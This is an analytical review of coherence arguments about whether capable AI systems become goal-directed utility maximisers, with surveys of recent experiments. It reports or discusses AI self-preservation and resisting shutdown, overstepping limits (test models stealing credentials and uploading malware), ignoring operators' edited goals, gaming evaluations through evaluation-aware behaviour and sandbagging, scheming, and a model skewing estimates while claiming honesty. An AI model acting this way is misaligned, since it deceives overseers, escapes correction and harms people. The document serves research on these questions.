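Training for accuracy can improve coherence by itself. Andrews cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts also reduced the profit a bettor could make from it, although the training did not target consistency. But this method requires questions with right answers, and most choices between a safe gamble and a risky one don't have a right answer.

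### Penalising broken axioms

For such choices, Andrews proposes penalising violations of the axioms directly. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and compute how far they are from fitting any utility function, for example by subtracting Afriat's index from 1. This requires no human ratings or known correct answers. Unlike testing a few selected axioms, it is guaranteed to detect any inconsistency with utility maximisation in the choices collected.

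Andrews would add a test of whether a model uses both its beliefs and its preferences when it chooses. A model might have coherent probabilities and a coherent ranking of outcomes but ignore the probabilities when it chooses. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition under which a finite set of investment choices fits one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns to money. Andrews knows of no one who has applied this condition to a language model.

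The penalty could remove only the inconsistencies that the training problems expose. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways, so that a change of answer between descriptions counts as a violation. To remove the classic preference reversal, the problems would also have to include both choosing and pricing. Dragonevskiy's failed runs suggest that a model might satisfy the penalty with a crude rule, such as spending every budget on whichever item comes first alphabetically.

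Even without such shortcuts, a model that passes could still have bad goals. A shopping assistant that consistently picked whatever paid the seller the highest commission would score 1, and the penalty would not push it towards serving the customer.

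## What the coherence arguments claim, and how the evidence bears on them

Andrews's penalty is a deliberate way of making models coherent. People who make coherence arguments expect capable AI systems to become coherent even if nobody sets out to make them so, because incoherent systems do badly by their own preferences. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and elsewhere. It runs as follows:

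1. If an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility for any utility function, then in some situation the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
2. Highly capable agents will not follow dominated strategies, because they will correct themselves, their developers will train the fault out of them, or more coherent rivals will displace them.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.
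4. Agents that act this way are goal-directed. They bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances, and for most goals this means gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

Omohundro was mainly interested in how a system would correct itself. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, even if no trader profits. He argued that competitors and natural selection remove only the irrational habits that others are currently exploiting, but that a self-improving AI would look for every vulnerability in its own design and remove those that did not take too many resources to fix. His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

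Omohundro thought the result could be dangerous even if the goal was harmless. He expected a robot that values only winning chess games to resist being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. He also expected it to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, since more resources would let it win more games.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to trade-offs. Suppose a hospital administrator moves money from a programme that would save eight old people to one that will save two children. Elsewhere in the budget, he twice chooses to save two old people instead of one child. Together, these decisions save the same number of children but four fewer old people. The first decision treats a child as worth at least four old people, and the others treat a child as worth no more than two. If each programme is small compared with the whole budget and his decisions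 don't fit a single exchange rate, he could rearrange the same money to save more people in one group and no fewer in the other. Trhlik and colleagues estimated exchange rates that changed with the writing task. A hospital that used those rates to divide one budget would waste lives in the same way.

### Does maximising utility mean having goals?

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed in any worrying sense, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct one, take whatever the agent would do after each possible history of the world, and let

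u(history, action) = 1 if the agent would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

The agent always gets the highest possible score. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. A language model that always picks the option labelled "A" would also get the highest score. Neither is dangerous, so we can't tell whether an agent is dangerous just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Shah still thinks developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but he thinks a theorem about consistent choice can't be the reason.

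Katja Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviours more likely. Her main point is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Under Shah's construction, these purchases can still count as coherent, since the program might value exactly this series of purchases. But if the program really favours better memberships and saving the user money, and weighs the two inconsistently, then its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change.

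Grace also argues that an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on a price of about twelve as it becomes more coherent. It is unlikely to end up wanting some exact sequence of red and blue trades, as Shah's construction would allow. Once it has settled on a price, it wastes less and so has more effect on the world, much as a company achieves more when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Grace concludes that if most agents change in this way, growing more coherent will usually make them more goal-directed.

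Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences. It is also hard to say what an agent "really" prefers if its behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Grace suggests that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Critics replied that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Researchers can now look inside a model for independent evidence, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they predicted a model's rankings from its internal activity, but such evidence doesn't yet define what a preference is.

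The disagreement was narrower than it first looked. In his exchange with Grace, Shah accepted that if a system already cares about some outcomes, coherence arguments give a reason to expect it to pursue them more consistently. He denied that they show why an intelligent system would care about outcomes in the first place. That concern for outcomes would have to come from how developers build and train the system, for example by rewarding it for results in the world.

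### Do incomplete preferences lead to losses?

People cite several theorems to show that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of them establishes this. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. De Finetti's theorem concerns sure losses, but it applies to probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

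Critics answered that a suitable theorem is easy to prove. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, so the real disagreement is over whether an agent loses anything by failing to rank some pairs of options.

Suppose an agent has been offered a job in Lisbon and has no preference between it and a job in Oslo. The agent isn't indifferent, because cutting the Lisbon salary by $1,000 wouldn't make it prefer Oslo. If someone offers to swap the Lisbon job for the Oslo job, the agent may accept. It may then also accept an offer to swap Oslo for Lisbon at the lower salary, which would leave it with the same job it started with for $1,000 less.

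This differs from the usual money pump because the agent doesn't prefer what it receives in either swap, so its preferences don't require it to accept. *Absolutist AI* (2023), drawing on Gustafsson's book, notes that we can show only that agents with incomplete preferences *may* follow dominated strategies, not that they must. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the original Lisbon job must then refuse the worse version. Refusing doesn't violate its preferences, since it never preferred the worse Lisbon job to Oslo. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen worked out a formal rule in 2023 that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

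Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if agents can safely leave some pairs of options unranked, those arguments don't apply to them either.

Thornley's defence of the rule assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last offer to the first. Real agents rarely know what is coming. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines someone who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and so has to refuse them all. Thornley can reply that she suffers from not knowing the future, which is not a fault in her preferences. But a developer who wants to know how an AI system will perform has to consider both its preferences and what it knows about the future.

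Another answer is that the rule makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the Lisbon job, it behaves like an agent that prefers Oslo to the worse Lisbon job. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems will behave, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. But the agent's apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers. If it had started with the Oslo job, it could have taken the worse Lisbon one without breaking the rule. No single utility function over the three jobs would predict both choices.

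### Undominated choices that maximise nothing

*Let's look for coherence theorems* uses a game to show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, even if its preferences are complete and transitive. The player can refuse to play, which leaves things as they are, or can name any whole number. The player loses if it matches a hidden number and wins otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But refusing never maximises expected utility. Since there are infinitely many numbers, some must have as small a probability as you like. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, naming any number whose probability is below one in 1,000,001 has higher expected utility than refusing.

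A commenter replies that someone who refuses such a good bet is missing a chance to make money, so a strategy can be bad without being dominated. That may be right, but if we call a strategy bad because it passes up a bet with excellent odds, we are already judging it by something like expected utility, which the argument was supposed to establish.

The argument for continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in value, has a similar gap. Bales points out that the closest thing to a money pump for it involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or smaller still. This looks odd, but the agent gets something for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI system designed to reduce suffering might behave this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Bales suggests that we could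 drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

Incomplete preferences have odd consequences when chance is involved. Suppose someone can't say how many apples an orange is worth, and has to choose between one of each and a coin toss for either three apples or three oranges. On average the toss gives one and a half apples and one and a half oranges, which is better than one of each at any rate of exchange, so on the usual theory of incomplete preferences she should take it. Yet she prefers neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each, so she prefers the gamble without preferring either of its possible results. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, with a rich enough range of outcomes, people with incomplete preferences can't both avoid this and satisfy the independence axiom. It suggests giving up independence, which would take an agent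 even further from maximising expected utility.

### Will capable systems avoid exploitation?

Even if incoherent agents are always exploitable in principle, capable agents will not necessarily become coherent. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro, arguing that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. Bales gives the most detailed version of this objection.

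Bales begins with institutions that seem to do well despite being exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, so they can fall into Condorcet's cycles, and the preferences of successive democratic governments can also form a cycle. Yet these companies operate in competitive markets, and democracies compete with other states. More intelligence might even make an agent easier to exploit. Some researchers have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales considers these observations suggestive and bases his argument on advantages and disadvantages instead.

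The benefits of coherence are smaller than they seem. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these work on perfectly coherent agents too. For example, a system that never makes circular trades can still lose its money to someone who understands the stock market better.

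Making a system coherent takes effort that developers could instead put into teaching it about the stock market. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also intractable if the system describes the world in much detail, so it would have to use an approximation or a cruder description.

The least obvious disadvantage of incoherence appears when a system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop one of these, so suppose it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which its designer considers worse. Lichtenstein's student was in much the same position when he agreed that his prices were inconsistent but thought every correction was false. Grace also says it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should want to become coherent, judged by its own preferences.

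Omohundro could answer some of this. He said only that a system would remove irrationalities if doing so didn't take too many resources, and his traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago loses out without anyone exploiting her. Bales accepts that a series of bad choices can arise without an exploiter, but says this justifies guarding against them only in situations likely to come up. He concludes that advanced AI will probably face pressure to maximise expected utility, most strongly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Grace's view, and much weaker than the claim that capable systems will be coherent everywhere.

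The pressure also depends on what developers reward. *Absolutist AI* discusses systems trained never to perform certain acts, whatever the benefits. If the reward depends on the acts as well as their outcomes, such a system loses no reward by obeying the prohibition, even when obeying leads to a worse outcome, so training does not push it to stop.

### When a new context makes a new outcome

A fine enough description of the options can explain away any reversal, as Broome's rule about context showed. Bales gives the example of an apparent money pump, in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. If so, "an apple now" and "an apple later"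 are different outcomes, and the agent's choices maximise a consistent utility function.

The changes of rank that Trhlik and colleagues found can disappear in the same way. They tested 50 outcomes in five contexts. If "a death prevented, chosen in a news article" and "a death prevented, chosen in a Reddit post" are different outcomes, the list has 250 entries, and one utility function can give each its own number. Changes of rank between contexts then no longer count as reversals. But this function has no number for a death prevented in a sixth context, such as a legal brief, so it can't predict what the model would choose there. A function over the original 50 outcomes would predict that choice, though it may be wrong. If the order of the options also counts as part of the outcome, the list grows to 500, and the function can't even predict what the model would choose when the options are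 swapped.

Bales therefore thinks a prediction has to start from limits on what an AI system is likely to value. One might assume, for instance, that its utility function is simple, or study present systems and expect later ones to resemble them. Much of the prediction then comes from these assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly concludes that we can infer little from coherence alone about which goals advanced AI will pursue.

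Including the context in each outcome's description doesn't always make the preferences coherent, however. Suppose a model chooses A over B in a news article and B over A in a Reddit post, but doesn't care whether A appears in an article or a post, and the same for B. Then it prefers A in an article to B in an article, is indifferent between B in an article and B in a post, prefers B in a post to A in a post, and is indifferent between A in a post and A in an article. These preferences form a cycle. To avoid it, the model must care about the context itself. An experimenter could test this by asking it to choose between contexts, for example between an article that favours A and a post that favours A. Trhlik and colleagues asked only for choices within a context, so their results are compatible with a cycle but don't establish one.

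Redescribing the outcomes also doesn't help the person who relies on the model. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. You refuse to buy one for $13, and then your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI is being consistent, but the two of you together could have done better. The business that sorts its leads with a model is in the same position if the model's ranking depends on how the business words the question. Users can therefore put pressure on a system to be coherent even where it has no reason of its own to change.

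### Testing each step against the experiments

Some reversals in current models lead to dominated strategies, as people showed by exploiting models' intransitive rankings. Others may come from incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational chooser can look irrational when an experimenter forces it to choose between options it can't compare. Nearly every experiment on language models uses forced choices. When a model's choice between two similar portfolios depended on which came first, the model may have had no ranking of them, though indifference would explain the result equally well.

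Incompleteness explains the conflict between choosing and pricing less well. If a model doesn't rank the P bet against the $ bet, it may favour either one on any occasion, but that doesn't explain why models tend to favour the P bet when choosing and the $ bet when pricing. Something about the task must affect which bet they favour, and this is what Slovic meant by a constructed preference.

A model that starts each session afresh also cannot use Thornley's rule, because it has no record of what it turned down. If it swaps the Lisbon job for the Oslo job in one session and the Oslo job for the worse Lisbon job in the next, it ends up with a worse job than it started with, even though neither swap went against its preferences. A short list of the options it had turned down would be enough to prevent this. Researchers could easily give models such a list and see whether they refuse the second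 swap, which would test whether a model with a memory avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

The claim that capable agents avoid dominated strategies is false of today's systems. The leading models of 2026 still priced bets in conflict with their choices, even at their highest reasoning settings. But Omohundro was describing systems powerful enough to examine and redesign themselves, and his prediction could still come true of those. If his defenders explained every failure by saying the model wasn't yet capable enough, no result could ever count against the prediction. To make it testable, they have to predict that reversals will become less costly as models improve.

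The step from utility to goals has the weakest support. Unlike Shah's trivial utility function, the functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted predicted choices not used to fit them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that an agent will seem goal-directed if a utility function is useful for predicting what it does. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions are a partial counterexample, since the fitted functions predicted what the models said they preferred but not what the models would work harder for. However, the models may not have believed the prizes were real, and a system trained over long periods to achieve results might behave differently.

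### What scale, reasoning and post-training suggest

The evidence on how coherence changes with scale is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Coherence rose with capability in Mazeika and colleagues' study, had no clear relation to size on Ajayi and colleagues' value ladders, and fell in Bini and colleagues' preference questions. One possibility consistent with all three results is that scale removes confusion about what the options are but doesn't by itself settle how to trade one good thing against another.

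Reasoning has mostly made answers steadier, but not coherent. It left most of the systematic gap between choosing and pricing in place, and it increased the effects of position or context in some models. A defender of coherence arguments can point out that Omohundro's prediction is about a system that looks for conflicts among its preferences, whereas these models were only thinking harder about one question at a time.

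The evidence on post-training is the least clear. Post-training seemed to make GLM-4.5's preferences far more orderly, but the clearest violations of transitivity among the Llama models were all in versions trained for chat or instructions. The results could differ because the training rewarded different things. Rewarding a consistent character could make preferences more coherent, while rewarding whatever people like could lead a model to copy their inconsistencies. Coherence would then depend on what developers train for, as we would expect on Shah's view, and there would be no general trend.

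Each position suggests a different pattern as models become more capable:

| Position | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Yudkowsky | Reversals cost less and less on all kinds of choices, until people can no longer find any to exploit | Costly reversals persist in systems that can examine and correct their own preferences |
| Grace | Reversals decline, and models pursue outcomes more consistently as they do | Models become more coherent but no more goal-directed |
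| Bales | Reversals decline in common situations and where someone might exploit them, but persist elsewhere | They decline just as fast where they cost nothing |
| Thornley | Circular trades can disappear while some pairs remain unranked, even after a small improvement to one option | Avoiding dominated trades always requires a complete ranking |
| Shah | Goal-directedness follows what developers train for, whatever happens to coherence | Models become goal-directed just by becoming more coherent |

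To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the same test to successive generations of models and measure how much the models lose through reversals. Counting reversals isn't enough, because flipping between two nearly equal bets loses almost nothing, while mispricing a contract may lose a great deal. Researchers would also need to separate random variation, which more reasoning can reduce, from a systematic gap between tasks. The test should include choices that developers have no reason to train on, because if a model was trained to resist a particular money pump, its resistance is evidence only that the training worked.

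Researchers could test the sharpest disagreement, between Omohundro and Bales, by adapting Cherry and colleagues' experiment, in which students became more consistent about hypothetical environmental choices after losing money on real bets. They could train a model in a market where other traders exploit its reversals, then test it on choices that nobody trades on, such as which of two habitats to protect. If its preferences became coherent there too, the result would support Omohundro's view that capable systems remove their inconsistencies in general, whereas coherence only for the goods it had traded would support Bales's view that the pressure toward coherence is local.

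## Whether unstable preferences make a model safer

Coherence arguments are worrying because they predict AI systems that pursue one goal persistently. If the danger comes from that persistence, the reversals in present models might offer some protection, since a model that ranks outcomes differently in a news article and an essay seems unlikely to carry out a long plan of its own. But they could also make models harder to test and easier to steer. Or they might have little to do with safety, and only make it hard to say what a model's goals are.

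### Consistent and scattered errors

The best-known evidence for the protective view comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently producing the wrong outcome or by producing a different outcome each time. To find out, they usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

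Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 mg, and three invented models each recommend a dose many times:

| Model | Recommended dose | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 13 mg | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7 mg or 13 mg, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
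| C | 10 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The researchers call the last column error-incoherence. Models A and B make equally large errors, but A behaves like a system with the wrong goal, while B behaves incoherently. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Error-incoherence is different from incoherent preferences. A model that always chooses the P bet but always puts a higher price on the $ bet has no variance in its answers, yet no utility function fits them. A model with one ranking and a lot of random noise has plenty of variance but no systematic reversals. *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore evidence about whether a model's failures repeat, and only indirectly about the reversals in the betting and framing experiments.

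### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. Across the tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions.

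Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning comes with more scattered errors. To check, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were still more scattered. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and does not show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent. Raising the models' reasoning budgets also gave evidence against that conclusion, because error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

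The results on scale were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

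The blogger RobertM objects, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability. None of them was optimizing for a different target, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue the wrong goal. He also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with scale in most of the experiments that tested this. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, disputes that reading but agrees that the relationship between scale and coherence is complex.

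### Why scattered errors are weak reassurance

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Even on their reading, an incoherent model is still dangerous, though in a different way.

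RobertM's main complaint is that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, the maximum incoherence, although it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. A very capable system could therefore count as a hot mess. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would still prefer the first model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably vary between copies and over time. In the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers also conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured and that they had overstated some of the implications, and they later revised their blog post.

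The two sides also disagree about scheming, in which a model hides its real goal until it can act on it. RobertM thinks the paper rules this out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answers that scheming would appear as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true when the model acts on its hidden goal, but a schemer that answers every test question correctly makes no errors on the test to split into bias and variance.

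An earlier argument has the same weakness. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a subtly misaligned and highly coherent AI might seem cooperative until it turned on people, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* responds that a clever enough coherent system could pretend to be incoherent.

The study also does not cover goals that come from flawed training. All the tasks used to measure bias had a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests to pass, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of these targets was seriously wrong. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

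Variance is often easy to remove. Averaging nine of model B's recommended doses would cut its variance from 9 to 1, but averaging model A's would still give 13 mg. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, the error the model makes consistently. Anyone who wants reliable answers has a reason to average them, though this is harder when an agent takes actions it can't undo. Even then, variance is a poor safeguard, because it makes the product worse and developers will keep trying to reduce it.

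Some critics think incoherence is the more urgent danger. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read long ago, fail to look for information that would reveal a hazard, or understand the situation and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the risky step, then prompting the agent to gather more information. Any failures that remain would reflect the agent's values. The post predicts that few will remain, and describes blundering agents in wide use as a greater concern than scheming ones. If that is right, making agents more coherent would prevent many accidents, although it might also make a badly motivated agent more effective.

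### Keeping a goal within one task

Instability can stop a model from carrying out a plan only if the model loses its goal while working on it; reversals between tasks are not enough. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having models manage a fictional hedge fund. The instructions told the model to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to cut emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step from 0, when all the money followed the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it went against the goal.

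Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. An earlier version of the experiment, *Technical Report* (2025), found some drift in every agent it evaluated, so newer models seem to drift less.

These results are compatible with the evidence of unstable preferences. GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers to moral and safety questions after a debate, yet GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, from the same family, kept to their trading goal under pressure. The trading instructions state the goal and remain in the model's context throughout. The task doesn't depend on how the model would rank two countries or price two bets. A model can therefore pursue a goal steadily within one task while its rankings of outcomes differ between tasks.

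Menon and colleagues suggest that agents' inability to hold goals over long tasks currently limits the risk from deception, and that agents that resist drift might also resist correction. Their results show that this limit is weakening, at least for goals that the model has been given. The experiment did not test goals that a model developed by itself, which might be less stable because no instruction would restate them.

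The models were not steady in every test. When the researchers had newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, the researchers edited the original instructions partway through to replace the profit goal with an emissions goal. Qwen3 235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. They may not have noticed the edit, but an operator who changed their instructions this way would find them still working towards the old goal.

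Real incidents show how much harm an agent can do within one task. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such incidents. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the models stole login details and uploaded malware after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. Anthropic was deliberately testing them with relaxed safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a model that kept pursuing its assigned goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The model did not need stable preferences about anything outside the exercise to do this. The small number of incidents does not show that instability usually protected people,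 since most test runs presumably gave the models no way to reach real systems.

### Passing a safety test in one framing

Developers usually test a model's safety by scoring its responses to a set of prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes the model would respond in much the same way to similar requests in ordinary use. Its pilot study presented the same requests as part of an evaluation, as part of a live service, or with neither description. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused more often when the prompt described an evaluation than when it described a live service, so a test whose prompts mention an evaluation would make the model look more cautious than it is. Its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed the opposite pattern.

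*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that describing a harmful request as hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points, while describing it as real or graded lowered compliance by 5–6 points. But the effect was statistically significant in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. A result will often carry over to another framing, but a tester can't assume that it will.

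The direction of an effect can also be hard to predict. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) measured how often models distorted information. Prompts that emphasised a goal increased distortion when the task involved medical claims and reduced it when the task involved album sales. A statement about incentives lowered the average rate from 36.7% to 32.5%, although one might expect incentives to encourage cheating. When the worst framing differs between tasks, a developer has to search for it on each task before treating a test result as a limit on distortion.

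Other changes seem to matter less. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared agents buying routine supplies with agents buying safety equipment. In almost every comparison, their rates of compliance with purchasing rules differed by no more than about 8 percentage points, and neither group was consistently more compliant. Each setting had only 25 trials, so an 8-point difference is two trials and could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that the stakes had no very large effect, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

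One remedy is to measure the effect of framing separately. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) labels each of 76 test tasks by whether its wording is openly harmful, whether it mentions a social benefit, and whether it presents people as obstacles. Researchers can then estimate how much of a model's score comes from these features. This makes the score easier to interpret, but the estimate leaves out any features that nobody thought to label.

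When a model's own dispositions determine its choices less firmly, those choices depend more on whoever controls what it reads. People other than testers can vary the framing for their own purposes. A seller can add a sentence to a product description, and a user can keep pushing back until a model gives way. In Menon and colleagues' trading experiment, a history of bad decisions redirected several models that had resisted direct pressure. An outsider who can write to an agent's records might therefore have more influence over it than one who can only argue with it.

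### Whether trust requires coherent values

Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If we can't use its choice in one situation to predict its choice in a similar one, we have no basis for relying on it, even if every choice we have seen was acceptable. They think coherence is probably necessary for an agent to act safely in situations unlike those in its training.

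The argument is strongest for agents with a lot of freedom. If a company lets an AI negotiate contracts, no list of tests can cover every offer it will receive, so the company has to infer how the AI will treat new offers from how it treated old ones. That inference is unreliable if how much risk the AI accepts for a better price changes with the wording of the offer.

Trusting a model in a narrow role doesn't require its preferences to be consistent in general. A patient can trust a dentist without knowing whether the dentist has consistent views about art. A bank can rely on a model that never transfers money without approval, even if the model ranks countries differently in essays and vlogs. The bank needs that one rule to hold across all the wordings and situations the model will encounter. General incoherence is a reason to doubt that it will, but the bank can test the rule directly.

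Ajayi and colleagues also suggest using their value ladders to train more coherent agents. This would make an agent with good values more dependable, but it could also make subtly bad values more consistent and so more likely to affect what the agent does in new situations. Developers would therefore want good evidence about what a model values before making those values more stable.

### Preferences that shape advice but hardly affect work

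Instability would matter less if the rankings that researchers measure had little effect on what models do. A reversal in such a ranking would make the model harder to describe, but neither safer nor more dangerous. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the rankings affect behavior, to find out whether models meet a condition for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model can sandbag to serve its own goals only if its preferences affect how well it works.

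The researchers asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, then tested the models' behaviour in separate sessions. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice matched their preferences almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is partly because the two questions are so similar, so the models' refusals are more informative. All five models declined to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked lower, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

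The effect on performance was much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better when working for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks that involved web searches or hacking challenges, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they had too few trials to detect a small one. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate strategies.

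In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, models also worked no harder for outcomes they ranked higher. Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override the models' preferences, in which case those preferences could reappear when the training is weaker or the task is ambiguous. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data that affect what a model recommends but don't motivate it to act.

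More recent evidence shows that a model's preferences can influence its work when the right answer is hard to check. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that its estimate was honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

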